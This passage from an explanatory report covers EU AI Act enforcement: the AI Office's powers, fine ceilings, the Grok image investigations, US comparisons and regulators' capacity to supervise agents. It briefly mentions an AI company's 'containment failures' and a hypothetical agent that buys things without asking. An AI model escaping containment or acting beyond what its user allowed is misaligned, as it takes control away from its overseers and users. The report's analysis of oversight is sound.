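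4. **Inspection.** Officials can enter M's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.
5. **Commitments.** M can offer to remove the setting. If the AI Office is satisfied, it can make the promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if M breaks the promise, the facts change materially or M's information turns out to be wrong.
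6. **Preliminary findings.** Before deciding against M, the AI Office must tell M what it has found and what measures it is considering. M can reply and see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents.
7. **Decision.** The AI Office can find a breach, order M to put it right within a reasonable period, and impose a fine. It must publish the decision. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or even increase the fine.

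The four-month limit applies only to the first reply. These articles set no time limit for the investigation itself, and an applicant who complains directly to the AI Office has no equivalent deadline. A national authority with weaker evidence may also write to the AI Office, but the deadline applies only to requests with "well-founded and sufficient reasons".

The AI Office loses its power to fine a company five years after a breach ends. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, with a limit of ten years. The rules would also let companies see the case file only through outside advisers.

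If the same setting were in Firm I's agent, the national authority would investigate both Firm I and D. It would have comparable powers to demand documents, inspect and order a withdrawal, but national law would govern much of the procedure. It might also need information about M's model. In a high-risk case, it can ask the AI Office to obtain this under Article 75(3), and the AI Office must pass on, within 30 days, whatever it considers relevant.

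### What a breach can cost

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, which depend on the rule broken and the size of the company. The limit is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. The amendments extended the lower limit, except for banned practices, to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category.

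The table uses invented turnovers of €10 billion for M (a large company), €100 million for Firm I (a small mid-cap) and €20 million for D (a small business).

| Breach | General limit | Firm M | Firm I | Employer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €300 million | €3 million | €600,000 |
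| False or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million | €1 million | €200,000 |

Firm I could therefore be fined more than a third of its annual turnover for a banned practice. These fines are maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated.

The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties on companies it supervises, for example if they refuse an inspection or ignore a decision. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for M.

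The fine can also depend on which authority supervises the company. The AI Office can apply the 3% limit to a breach of any provision that applies to the companies it supervises. A national authority can apply that limit only to breaches of the duties listed in Article 99, and relies on its own country's penalties for other breaches. Article 99 does not list the duty to support staff's AI literacy, so M and Firm I could face quite different fines for neglecting it.

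### AI Act enforcement so far

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). By early December, no authority appeared to have announced a decision or fine under Article 5.

On 2 December, the day the bans on intimate images and child abuse material took effect, the European Commission used a different law, the DSA, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. It also pointed the public to an online complaint tool for systems under the AI Office's supervision and stated that people can enforce the bans directly in court. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible after the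 ban began. A day or so is too short to judge the ban, but the bans evidently don't remove anything by themselves.

The AI Office has moved faster on models. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that these requests concerned the two companies' containment failures that summer. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

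The AI Office could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though the decision might slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. The cases would fall under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. They would also test how far the Act covers a model before its release, which is disputed.

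### Four investigations into sexualised images

The largest enforcement effort of 2026 over AI-made images began without the AI Act. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok undress people in photographs, including children. Authorities in the EU and Britain opened these investigations:

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Law | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | January | DSA | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? |
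| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | February | GDPR | Did X process people's personal data lawfully? |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | January | Online Safety Act | Did X protect people in the UK from illegal content? |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office | February | UK data protection law | Did X and its sister company xAI use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? |

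In January, Article 5 did not yet ban such images, but the DSA already required X to examine the risks of its service. Investigators are also checking whether X should have sent a special risk report before it introduced Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the Commission's case as still undecided in December. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that new bans are a better answer than vigorously enforcing the rules that already existed. This criticism is fair in the Grok case, because X was plainly subject to the DSA, but it is weaker for a small nudification website. The maker of such a site has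 no duty under the DSA to assess systemic risks but does fall under Article 5.

Firm I is in a similar position to that website. A desktop agent that runs on a customer's computer is not an online platform, so an authority concerned about images it helped make would rely on the AI Act and the GDPR.

If the AI Office now investigates Grok under the new bans, it can use the DSA file only with the company's consent. Recital 32 sets this condition whenever authorities use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other. This protects companies from having answers they had to give for one purpose used for another. But it could make two teams within the Commission collect much of the same evidence.

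### Public enforcement in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mainly relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. These authorities don't have to decide whether an agent is high-risk or who made its model. If Firm I advertises that its agent always asks before buying, but the agent regularly orders things without asking, the advertisement may be deceptive.

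The FTC alleged, for example, that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. A final order in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Since May 2026, the FTC has also enforced the Take It Down Act's rule that platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. That rule covers platforms that publish users' content, so it wouldn't normally apply to a desktop agent.

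State attorneys general have applied ordinary law to AI systems that judge people. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged some Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. California's attorney general began investigating xAI over Grok's images in January 2026, about two weeks before the European Commission opened its case. Texas's attorney general can also use the state's AI statute.

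| | EU, under the AI Act | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | A duty attached to a role, a model or a kind of use | A misleading claim, an unfair practice or unlawful discrimination |
| Who can act | The AI Office or a national authority, depending on who built what | The FTC and any affected state, sometimes together |
| Money | Fines up to a share of worldwide turnover | Often a settlement; the FTC generally can't fine a first unfair or deceptive practice unless a specific rule or statute allows it |

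The American approach works well when something has visibly gone wrong. But vendors get less warning about what they have to build in, and a company that sells nationwide may face dozens of attorneys general enforcing different statutes. The EU sets more requirements in advance, but enforcing them takes more expertise because an authority may have to assess whether a safeguard is adequate before anyone has been hurt.

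### Whether regulators can keep up with agents

Critics doubt that European authorities have that expertise. An agent's behaviour can change when its vendor updates the model or when a website it uses changes. An authority therefore needs enough skilled staff, access to the system and a way to monitor it over time.

#### Staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They are the staff best placed to test a model or an agent. Others in the office handle legal and economic work.

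The amendments barely help with this problem. Under the new Article 64(3), as copied by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office is to get "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the EU's budget negotiators still decide how much it gets. The AI Office can charge companies for the cost of cases in which it finds non-compliance, but that money arrives too late to hire the investigators, and the fines go into the EU's general budget. The power to appoint outside experts is more useful, as long as there are enough experts who don't work for the companies under investigation.

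National authorities may be in a worse position. The legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because countries were slow to set up their authorities. Those authorities will supervise Firm I and nearly all deployers, while the AI Office concentrates on far fewer model makers and large platforms.

Long cases also take up staff time. The Commission spent two years investigating X before it imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, in late 2025. That case, which concerned matters such as X's blue checkmarks, is separate from the one about Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support. Defending the fine takes lawyers who could otherwise work on new cases.

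#### Technical access

The objection about access is now much weaker. In May 2026, a spokesperson quoted in Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) said only that the EU would obtain access to models "if needed" once its enforcement powers began. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access. It can also order companies to provide explanations and keep their data for the systems it supervises.

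These powers have some gaps. Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. If M's engineers all work in California, the AI Office would depend on remote inspection, documents, and penalties for refusing to cooperate. A national authority investigating Firm I can examine the program that carries out the clicks, but it cannot use the 30-day procedure to get information about M's model in most cases that are not high-risk, which will include many office agents.

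#### Monitoring over time

The new powers help least with continuous monitoring. An inspection shows only how the agent works that day, and M could release several versions during the four months the AI Office spends considering whether to act. A retention order partly solves this if it covers old model versions, settings and activity logs, because investigators can then reconstruct what the agent did for D. But the order can't recover logs that M never kept or had already deleted.

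Providers must report serious incidents, but for high-risk systems this duty will matter only once the rules for those systems apply. Even then, it would not cover many failures of an ordinary office agent. For example, an agent's sending one confidential file to the wrong person may cause real harm without meeting the Act's definition of a serious incident.

It would be better for vendors to keep suitable logs and test each major update, and for authorities to check samples of both, than for an authority to monitor agents constantly. An agent's activity consists largely of screenshots, so a regulator watching it live would see applicants' CVs, private emails and User U's shopping. The AI Office could get M to accept this arrangement through binding commitments, such as a promise to have an independent tester examine every new version for two years. Articles 75a to 75d give national authorities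 no equivalent power, so whether they could require the same of Firm I would depend on their general powers and on national law.
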